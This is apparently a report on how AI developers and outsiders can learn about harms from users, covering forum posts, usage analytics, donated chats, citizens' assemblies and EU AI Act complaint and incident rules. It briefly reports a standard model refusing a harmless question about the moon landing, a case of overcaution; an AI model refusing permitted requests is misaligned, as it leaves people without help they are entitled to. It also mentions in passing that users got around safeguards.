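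AI-written posts are hard to interpret because people post them for different reasons. On the ChatGPT forum, the share of posts with long passages of AI-written prose rose from 1.0% to 6.8% in April 2025. Users seem to have been sharing what the chatbot had written for them, so deleting those posts as spam would have removed evidence of their attachment to it. Other AI-written posts might be real complaints that someone asked a chatbot to tidy up, or fake ones from a competitor's bot. The Google-led filter selects posts by subject, so it would let a convincing fake through.

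About half of each day's posts on the ChatGPT forum came from people posting there for the first time. No small group was dominating the discussion, which is reassuring, but a fake campaign would also use new accounts. Before acting on a spike in posts, staff should check whether it also appears on other sites.

### What developers learn from conversations

A developer can look for early signs in its own usage records without waiting for users to post. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study conversations with Claude without staff reading them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how it works. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude describes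 each cluster. The tool drops any cluster with too few people or conversations. Staff see only the descriptions and the counts.

This is a good way to discover what kinds of problems occur, but a poor way to count them. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will report a problem in nearly all of them. It also tends to interpret conversations too negatively, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic tells researchers not to use these clusters to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable", and using fixed categories for counting. Anthropic's original accuracy tests covered the subjects of conversations, not Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which a safety team would most want to know about.

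OpenAI regularly publishes figures on what people use ChatGPT for. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the October 2026 release, for which a language model classified a million consumer messages a month. People aged 65 and over sent 2.7% of them in September 2026, up from 0.9% in July 2024. A developer that tests whether groups are overrepresented should therefore regularly update its figures for each group's share of usage.

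Usage figures can also help explain a trend in posts. Posts about programming declined on the ChatGPT forum, and Dai, Garcia and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT for programming had become routine or the discussion had moved elsewhere. The decline may also reflect a change in use, since programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of consumer requests in OpenAI's figures. Those figures exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so some programmers may have switched to it.

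OpenAI also leaves out business accounts, under-18s, people who have deleted their accounts and those who don't allow training on their data. Some of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but they mean a safety team needs another way to learn about teenagers and people who closed their accounts because of a bad experience.

### Letting outside researchers study the data

Companies choose which usage data to publish. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that partly answered this criticism. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage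 data.

The researchers never saw users' conversations. Anthropic ran their questions through Insights and gave them the resulting clusters and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but the contracts let them publish findings that embarrassed the company. In each study, Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed, mostly descriptions of how users had got around safeguards. It also made the final decision on what data to share and chose partners it already knew. The studies were more independent than a company report, but less independent than a regulator would want.

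The questions were hard to check because nobody could read the conversations to see whether a badly worded question had produced a misleading cluster. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but people use WildChat more casually than Claude, so some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations. The Stanford team reports in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) that it labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question, and that a Claude model initially agreed with those labels only 56% of the time.

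The pilot was also slow. The partnerships began in February, the conversations came from April and May, and Anthropic published the first results in August. Stanford found that over half of the conversations involved consequential work, such as legal or financial questions, which is useful for deciding what to test. But none of the three teams set out to find a dangerous fault, so the pilot doesn't show whether outsiders could catch one this way. To do so, they would need a standing set of approved questions and new counts after every model update.

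### Conversations that users share

Outsiders can get conversations without going through the company by asking users for them. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, two AI companion services. Of 303 users in an earlier survey, 167 had agreed to donate their conversations. Removing screenshots and pure role-play left 114 conversations from 110 adults.

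They found behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as depending mainly on the AI to cope with distress, in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm in about 12 of them (10.5%). But only 9.8% of the users' messages showed the behaviour. Checking one message at a time could easily miss a pattern that is obvious over several weeks.

The 63.2% is not a reliable estimate of the rate among all companion users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), another study of donated companion chats, warns that users choose what to share. People may withhold conversations they are ashamed of, while those most devoted to their companion may be keen to show it off, and it's hard to know which effect is larger.

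Better tools may persuade more people to take part. *AI-Wrapped* (2026) describes a website that removes personal details, lets people review their data before sharing it, and gives them a summary of their habits in return. Payment also helps. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 paid volunteers in the United States. However, people willing to sell their chat history may not be typical users.

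The AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads, combines seven collections that researchers had gathered with users' consent. According to Guo, it holds 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models. Anthropic, by contrast, could analyse about 400,000 sessions in a single study of its coding tool. The Observatory's conversations date from 2023 to 2025, so they can't give early warning about a model released last month. They can still reveal subjects that companies avoid. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study based on WildChat, notes that recent company reports on usage didn't mention erotic content.

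The two sides have different blind spots:

| Question | Developer | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| How common is this use? | Can count it in its own product | Relies on company figures or volunteers |
| What did the chatbot say? | Usually has the conversation | Has it only if the user shared it |
| Which version answered? | Knows exactly | Often has to guess from the date |
| What happened to the user afterwards? | Knows only if the user comes back and mentions it | Can look for a post or interview the user |
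| Did it affect anyone else? | Rarely finds out from conversations | May find a post by a relative |
| Do other companies' chatbots do it too? | Sees only its own | Can compare them |

Developers could fill some of these gaps by interviewing users, and outsiders could fill others if companies published version numbers and regular counts. Until then, an outsider who notices a rise in posts will often need the developer's help to learn how many people are affected.

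### Privacy and surveillance

People who make something public haven't necessarily agreed to let researchers study it. For *ShareChat* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues collected 142,808 conversations from links that users had shared publicly. Some of those users may have meant the link for one friend. In July 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sharing feature after search engines indexed thousands of chats, some containing personal information, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google* (2025).

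Researchers can reduce the risk even when they can't ask everyone for consent. Rowe and colleagues respected deletions, paraphrased every quotation and planned to release summaries instead of the original posts, so that nobody could find an author by searching for a phrase. Nguyen and colleagues analysed the companion chats on their own computers instead of sending them to an AI company.

Monitoring private conversations is more intrusive than reading a forum. One person in the Google-led study had told a chatbot about intrusive thoughts, then deleted the account and was "terrified" that the police would see the chats. If people expect to be watched, those who most need help may stop talking to the chatbot, and the developer will no longer see signs that they are struggling. Users have some reason to be suspicious. Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, tested 20 popular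 chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one other company, and three sent readable conversation text to an analytics service. A developer that wants people to accept safety monitoring should keep it separate from advertising and say who can open an individual conversation, and when.

For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the data it was about to publish. They couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that the published data were safe. But Anthropic had limited the exercise to what an outsider could learn, so it didn't cover how the company uses conversations internally.

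After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. That will better protect people's privacy but also hide rare faults. If Claude recommended the same lethal dose to five people, the tool would probably drop their cluster before anyone saw it. A developer needs a separate search for life-threatening advice. A few authorised staff should be able to open the conversations it flags, and the developer should record each time they do.

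## Asking a panel or a citizens' assembly

Report forms, forum posts and usage records show a developer what people chose to write down. To learn anything else, the developer has to pick some people and ask them.

The case for asking a panel or citizens' assembly is clearest for questions of value. Complaints can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about salt, but they can't settle whether it should write campaign speeches, because people happy with the current rule have no reason to complain.

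Asking also reaches people who never complain. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs public consultations on AI, asked people around the world about others they knew. Its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, reports that 13.7% said someone they knew had had deeply concerning or reality-distorting interactions with AI. This doesn't mean that 13.7% of users have had such interactions, because each person knows many others. But friends and relatives evidently notice problems that may never be reported.

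Some rules have to exist before anyone gets hurt. For example, a hospital that is about to let an AI agent reorder patients' medicines has no reports to aggregate yet.

An ordinary poll is enough for a simple question. But Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals. If the question involves a trade-off most people have never considered, they need information and time before their answers mean much.

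### Four consultations

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's preferences with the company's model specification, the written statement of how its models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a repeated international consultation on AI.

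In the fourth example, Taiwan's government convened an assembly in 2024 on fraudulent online adverts, many of which used deepfakes. Audrey Tang, the country's former digital minister, describes the assembly in a transcript on archive.tw.

| Consultation | People | What each person did | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Voted on about 38 short statements | A list of principles and a research model trained on it |
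| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to each of 5–20 prompts | Proposed changes to the specification, some of which OpenAI adopted |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people a round, in 55–65 countries | Answered questions in an online dialogue | Open data for labs and governments |
| Taiwan's fraud assembly | 447 people | Deliberated at tables of ten | Ideas that had persuaded a whole table |

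AmCham Taiwan's *Using AI to Strengthen Democracy* (2024) describes what seems to be the same Taiwanese assembly as a six-hour online event with 450 citizens. But it dates the project to early 2023 and reports just over 100,000 invitations, rather than the 200,000 Tang gives.

### Choosing the people

Taiwan's government sent text messages to random phone numbers, then chose participants who matched the wider population. A lottery keeps the organiser from favouring its allies, but people who answer such a message still differ from those who ignore it. By Tang's figures, only about one in 450 of those contacted took part.

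Huang and colleagues used a survey company to recruit a sample that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it by race because the company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. The screening made the data cleaner, but it would have excluded people whom safety teams struggle to reach, such as a rejected job applicant who had never heard of generative AI.

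International samples are harder still. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how closely seven rounds of Global Dialogues matched the world's population. Evan Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project, so this was partly a self-assessment, and it was a frank one. Their index is

1 − ½ × the sum of |share of sample − share of population| over all groups

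A sample that matches the population perfectly scores 1. If women are half the population and 60% of the sample, the score is 1 − ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.9.

Global Dialogues averaged 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent. When Hadfield and Konya divided people by country, gender and age together, the average fell to 0.34, which means about two-thirds of the sample would have had to come from other groups to match the population. A sample of 1,000 people can't fill all 2,699 of these groups proportionally, but it could still have scored about 0.79. Claims about women in general are fairly safe with this data, but a claim about older women in one country may rest on two or three people, or none.

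If too few people from a group take part, analysts can give their answers more weight. But when one person's answer counts ten times, so does any mistake in it. If nobody from a group took part, weighting cannot recover that group's views.

For many safety decisions, the panel should represent the people affected rather than the world's population. A hospital choosing rules for its AI scribe should sample its own patients and include extra people who take several medicines, since a wrong dose could harm them most. It can then report those patients' answers separately.

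### Briefing and discussion

OpenAI's participants ranked answers one prompt at a time, without hearing from each other. The company acknowledges that participants didn't weigh one principle against another, so they could judge erotica, for instance, without considering children's safety. Their rankings record first reactions, which are good evidence of what people like in an answer but weaker evidence of what rule they would choose after thinking about it.

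In Taiwan, participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could advance, and AI only facilitated. This rule stops a loud majority from imposing its view, but it can also let one stubborn person block a good idea. In another transcript from archive.tw (2025), Tang explains that Taiwanese people who remember martial law reject censorship as a response to a crisis. This had already ruled out takedowns, so the country had to find other answers to online fraud.

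An online collective dialogue is a cheaper middle option. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process in which organisers recruit 200–300 people representative of the public, explain the issue to them, let them deliberate, and then ask for their views. A moderator can add questions when unexpected points come up.

In a collective dialogue, participants answer questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a dialogue has about ten such questions and takes each person between 15 minutes and an hour. The UN has run more than 60 of these dialogues, including during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. An hour is enough to correct a basic misunderstanding about how a chatbot works, but it is probably too short for a panel to question experts and change its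 mind about, say, how many false alarms are acceptable for each suicide prevented.

### Combining the views

The method for combining answers can determine the outcome. Huang and colleagues used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They started with 21 example statements and required participants to cast 30 votes before writing any, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation.

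The software then sorted voters into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a statement, then with this experiment's group sizes about 76% of voters are in favour. The statement would easily win a majority vote, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74.

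The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing principles. This set the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which has no meaning outside this experiment. If the voters had formed four groups, a statement with 86% support in each would have scored 0.55 and been left out.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, since neither opinion group could impose a principle that the other firmly rejected. But this protects only groups that vote alike and are large enough for the software to find. Wheelchair users scattered across both groups, for example, could lose every vote. Organisers who care about a particular minority should count its votes separately instead of relying on the software to find it.

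### What the trained model showed

In Constitutional AI, a developer trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, known as a constitution. Huang and colleagues turned the public's statements into instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution: the public's or the standard one Anthropic had published for Claude.

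About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The resulting model showed less bias than the standard one in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge and school maths.

Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. They slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, but its lead of 22 Elo points means raters would choose it in only about 53 of 100 comparisons. The models differed more visibly in style. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

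Ordinary people's rules didn't make the model worse, which had been a reasonable worry, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the model obeyed them. The researchers didn't measure that directly, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle. A public rule, such as one that a chatbot should admit uncertainty, can't be relied on to protect people until someone tests whether the chatbot follows it. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflicted.

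### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI compared people's rankings with its specification by having a reasoning model apply the specification to the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but the model was trained on human preference data, so part of that agreement may come from its training rather than the specification. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

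OpenAI's staff and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, sets out some of the results:

| Subject | What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted, with new wording that covers any topic, politician or party |
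| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Many supported it | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work |

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the same decisions. The adopted change mostly clarified an existing permission. OpenAI did not adopt either proposal that would have loosened the rules further, because of its judgement about risk. It had warned that the more fundamental a rule was, the less likely public input was to change it. OpenAI has also maintained its refusal on political targeting, and its *Political campaigning restrictions* bans campaign messages aimed at particular individuals or segments of voters, even if a person reviews each message before it is sent.

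By the standard of most consultations, this was a good response. OpenAI published the data and said what it had refused and why. But it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Sending each one a two-line summary and a yes-or-no question would have been an easy way to check. It's best to promise that step, with a date, before the consultation starts.

### Turning answers into tests

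A panel's report covers one version of a chatbot, but a developer can run a test built from the panel's answers on every version.

About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the United States helped the Collective Intelligence Project produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers for political bias. The project found over 70% consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. Similarly, a panel of patients might decide that an AI scribe should flag any dose that isn't clearly audible. The hospital could then test each new version on 50 recordings with mumbled doses before letting doctors use it.

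In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had participants write about 15,000 criteria, such as "present arguments for and against", for judging answers to 986 prompts. It used these criteria to score new answers, then asked 982 people to rank those answers. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order.

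The gap between those figures matters if a safety team plans to rely on such a test, because the test captures the average person's view much better than any individual's. Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but they acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample. A developer should keep the full list, including criteria that conflict, so that someone can check whether a new version pleases most people by failing a few badly.

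The effect of Global Dialogues is harder to trace. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the UK and US AI safety institutes used its findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The Project doesn't name any decision that the findings changed.

### The campaign for a citizens' track

Some value questions cross borders. In 2026, a campaign group called the Citizens' Track on AI began pressing for public deliberation to have a formal place in international AI talks, especially the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance (no relation to Global Dialogues). Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

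The campaign launched its report in July, alongside events in Geneva, and later that month sent recommendations for the next round of UN talks. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* mainly calls for "docking points", places in the official process where leaders hear, consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations around the world. It also calls on funders to pay for grassroots assemblies and identifies the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as an opportunity.

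Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, argues on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Landemore, 2026) that elected officials, experts and companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide what AI is for. She proposes global public deliberation.

A docking point would count only as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but it would be better than having no channel. It would also be slow, though that matters little for a lasting question such as whether an AI system should ever decide alone who gets a hospital bed.

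### Standing panels and short surveys

Finding and briefing people takes much of the time in any consultation. In a live collective dialogue, each question takes only a few minutes once everyone is present. A standing panel saves time by recruiting members once and consulting them repeatedly. If a hospital kept 60 briefed patients on call, it could send them sample notes from a new scribe on Monday and have their comments by Wednesday.

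Repeated contact also lets the organiser see whether the same people have changed their minds. The Collective Intelligence Project announced panels of this kind for 2026. Until then, its dialogues had asked new questions every other month, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. An eighth round, described in the Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share the wealth AI creates. A round every two months is quick for an international survey, but ChatGPT is updated more often.

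Panel members gradually become less like the people they represent. They learn more about AI than their neighbours know, and some may grow fond of the staff who run the panel. The organiser can replace a third of the members every few months and compare the newcomers' answers with those of the longer-serving members. Hitzig and colleagues made a similar comparison by inviting 297 new people alongside 685 from the original study. Their scores predicted both groups' choices about equally well, so returning participants hadn't changed much, at least after one round.

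### Interviews conducted by AI

A survey can reach thousands of people but rarely includes good follow-up questions. Anthropic built an AI interviewer that can ask them. Anthropic first tested it by interviewing 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. In December 2025, the company opened the interviews to Claude users generally. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews from 159 countries in 70 languages.

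The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people took part in seven days. The results were published in March 2026, about three months later. Claude classified the answers, and Anthropic says its researchers validated and interpreted the findings. Anyone who wants safety warnings from interviews like these needs a separate route for urgent cases, so that an account of a poisoning doesn't have to wait for the report.

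Large numbers don't make the sample representative. All these people used Claude and agreed to talk to an AI, so the study left out patients whose doctors use it and people who had given up on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans on their willingness to join discussions run by a person or by an AI system. It found an "AI penalty", meaning that people thought less of the AI-run version. If that holds for interviews, AI-run interviews will underrepresent people who distrust AI.

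Privacy concerns may discourage others from taking part. Anthropic tells participants that it may link their answers across interviews and combine them with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Linking answers makes it possible to follow people over time, but someone describing a frightening experience may want a one-off conversation, and the interviewer should offer one.

The company also launched a regular survey on work in April, and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gave the first findings. Two months from launch to publication is reasonably fast for economic research but slow for safety decisions.

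### Simulated respondents

The available evidence suggests that a developer shouldn't consult a language model in place of affected people. A model can play a 70-year-old farmer or a single mother and answer a questionnaire in seconds, which is fast enough to use before every release, but its answers would need to match those of real farmers and mothers.

Collective Constitutional AI gives a small reason for caution about using models as stand-ins for people. It compared the opinions of its two models with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The model trained on the public's principles matched every political group less well than the standard model did, by 2–3 percentage points. The researchers think this was because it declined to give political opinions more often, as the public's principles on impartiality encouraged it to do. A model that does this is a poor stand-in for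 people with political opinions. The test measured the models' own answers, not their ability to play a particular person, but it shows that a developer's training choices can change the results.

OpenAI's work provides another. OpenAI asked a model to work out from the data which rules people wanted. The model missed that people would value a chatbot recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent, though a human researcher noticed this. The automated judge, which applied OpenAI's specification rather than imitating anyone, also disagreed with real people most on sex, politics and pseudoscience, the subjects on which a developer most needs to ask them.

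The Collective Intelligence Project has built a test that uses real answers from Global Dialogues to check whether models reproduce, distort or erase the views of different demographic groups. A developer considering simulation should first run this kind of check on each group separately, because a good average score can hide the fact that a model caricatures a small minority.

Even a perfect imitation of someone's opinions would have no experiences to report, such as having taken the wrong dose of a medicine. Simulation is more useful for preparing a consultation, for example by finding questions that people could read in two ways. OpenAI had a model write answers from different viewpoints and real people rank them, which seems a sensible way to divide the work.

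### Pay and fatigue

Unpaid panels favour people with spare time. Paid panels attract some people who care mainly about the money, but that is the smaller problem. An organiser can discard careless answers but can't recover the views of a carer who couldn't afford to attend.

Payments to participants needn't be large. Huang and colleagues paid the people who rated their models at least $15.50 an hour, which was then California's minimum wage. At that rate, paying 1,000 people to answer questions for 20 minutes would cost about $5,200, and paying 450 people to deliberate for six hours would cost about $42,000. Recruitment, translation and facilitators would raise the total, perhaps to several times as much. A leading AI company could easily afford this, though it would be a large expense for a patients' charity.

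The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, quoted in an essay by the Odyssean Institute, considers democratising AI too "resource intensive" and would rather make existing government bodies more democratic. A regulator could combine the two by commissioning a panel before writing a rule. It would then have both the public's view and the legal power to act on it.

Tired participants give worse answers, and the people harmed most often may also be asked most often. Polis spreads the work across participants. In the 2023 experiment, the average participant voted on about 38 of the 275 statements. Organisers can also check whether an earlier panel has answered the question. They should tell people what happened to their last answers before asking them for more.

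### Who frames the question

A sponsor can influence the outcome without changing any votes, by controlling what participants see. OpenAI chose every prompt its participants saw. In the 2023 experiment, moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because rewriting a constitution couldn't give the model any means of reporting. That was true, but it meant they dropped a demand about safety because it didn't fit the training method.

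The Odyssean Institute's essay also criticises the briefing for vague statements such as "AI should be more convenient". That statement is vague, but another of the essay's examples, that an AI should "say when it doesn't know", is a very useful safety rule.

Summaries can also mislead. The Collective Intelligence Project's annual review reports that 58% of people agreed AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. Its *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% for nearly the same question and uses 58% for the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives. The project has also published two different totals for participants in 2025, more than 6,000 and over 10,000, while the seven rounds that Hadfield and Konya list add up to 7,522. Readers can check at least some of this because the project publishes its data.

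Publishing the data is one good safeguard. Participants should also be able to add questions, and the organiser should publish a list of everything it removed. On a contentious subject, the organiser can split the panel randomly in half, give each half a different wording, and check whether the result changes. An independent body should run the process where possible. Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, so a company's own consultation starts with a credibility problem even if it is well run.

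### Whether the result should bind anyone

None of the four sponsors had to follow the result of its consultation. In an essay, the Odyssean Institute sees a similar weakness in OpenAI's 2023 programme, which funded ten teams to find democratic ways of steering AI. The teams' advice was not binding. The institute compares the programme to market research and argues for enforceable institutions instead.

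In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who used to work on governance at Meta, suggests a gentler alternative in which the public sets values and priorities and experts work out how to carry them out. Over time, a "People's Constitutional AI Council" could move from giving input to exercising oversight. Rose cites Tang's figures on public trust in Taiwan, which rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government adopted new ways of involving people. A lot else happened in Taiwan in those six years, so the figures can't show how much of the rise came from participation.

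OpenAI refused to allow political targeting, although many participants wanted the chatbot to write tailored political messages. The refusal is a good test of the case for binding votes. If the participants' preferences had been binding, roughly 1,000 people who had judged sample answers in isolation could have allowed personalised persuasion of millions of voters, who were also affected but had not been consulted.

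That argument works against binding surveys of users, but much less against letting a well-briefed panel of the people who would bear the risk decide a narrow question. For example, a hospital could reasonably let a panel of its patients veto the storage of recorded appointments. For broader questions, the organisation should at least bind itself to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and let someone outside check whether it carried out those it accepted.

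## Using regulators' complaint and incident channels

A complaint to a regulator should have more effect than feedback through a company's own panel or report form, because the company can choose not to act on that feedback, while a regulator can order it to change its product. But the AI laws of the EU, California and New York give authorities firm duties when a developer reports an incident, and very few when a member of the public does.

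### Complaining about an AI system in the EU

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the responsible authority if they have grounds to believe someone has broken it. Complainants don't have to be users or to have suffered harm. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, lists affected individuals, consumers and public-interest organisations among those who can complain.

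Which authority is responsible depends on who built the system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. If a small company builds an AI scribe on another company's model, for example, a patient has to complain about it to a national authority.

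The AI Office takes complaints through a web form, which the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page describes. People can write in any official EU language, but they must give their name and contact details, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged breach in detail. They get a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit.

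The EU AI Act only requires authorities to take complaints into account when they supervise the market. It doesn't guarantee a decision or set a deadline. An amendment adopted in July 2026 lets the AI Office use its powers after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The office can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to explain its system. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company and have the system withdrawn.

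National authorities get better treatment from the AI Office than individuals do. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give its reasons if it won't. Someone who wants an answer might therefore try persuading a national authority to make the request. The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, and fifty similar complaints with transcripts would help it more than a single complaint.

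### The AI Office's three routes

By August 2026, the AI Office had published instructions for three routes. PPC Land, a news site on digital advertising, compared them. One of them, the whistleblower tool, dates from November 2025, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool (Article 85) | Anyone | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
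| Downstream complaints (Article 89) | Companies that build on another company's general-purpose model | The model maker's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower tool | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional link to the developer | Suspected breaches by model makers and by systems the AI Office supervises | Yes, if they wish |

The general tool has a serious gap because it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Those articles require the makers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). If a developer conceals an incident in which its model injured someone, a company that builds on the model can complain and an employee can report it anonymously, but the injured person can't use the public form.

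Companies may be reluctant to step in on that person's behalf because they would be accusing their own supplier under their own name. PPC Land notes that the supplier can get access to the file. The Commission keeps the file for ten years after the case closes.

### What developers must monitor and report

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. The data can come from the organisations using the system or from "other sources". Complaints are an obvious source, but a developer could meet the requirement without asking any affected people.

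Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The system can be an indirect cause. The procedure is:

1. The developer reports to the authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, ten if somebody died, and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first.
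2. It investigates without delay, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It mustn't alter the system during the investigation in a way that could hide the cause before it has told the authority.
3. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

Because of the rule against altering the system, a developer that wants to fix a fault quickly should tell the authority before changing anything and keep a working copy of the faulty version.

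For AI that is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and medical-device law deals with injuries.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The position in early December 2026 is:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025; new bans covering sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026 |
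| Duties of general-purpose model makers (Articles 53 to 55) | 2 August 2025; makers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Public and downstream complaints (Articles 85 and 89) | 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Definition of high-risk systems, and most duties attached to them | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices |

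The amendment postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, but not Articles 72 and 73. Until December 2027, developers can therefore argue that neither article yet applies to any system. The Commission's guidance on planning the monitoring isn't due until September 2027.

If a hiring tool starts rejecting disabled applicants in January 2027, an applicant can complain to the national authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, but can't claim that the developer has broken the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because those won't apply yet. Discrimination and data protection laws will still apply, and for the next year they will probably be more useful to the applicant than the AI Act.

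The amendment's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards weren't ready and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. That is a fair reason to postpone detailed design requirements but a weaker one to postpone incident reports, since a company can report a death without a technical standard. The EU could have defined the systems first and postponed only the design requirements.

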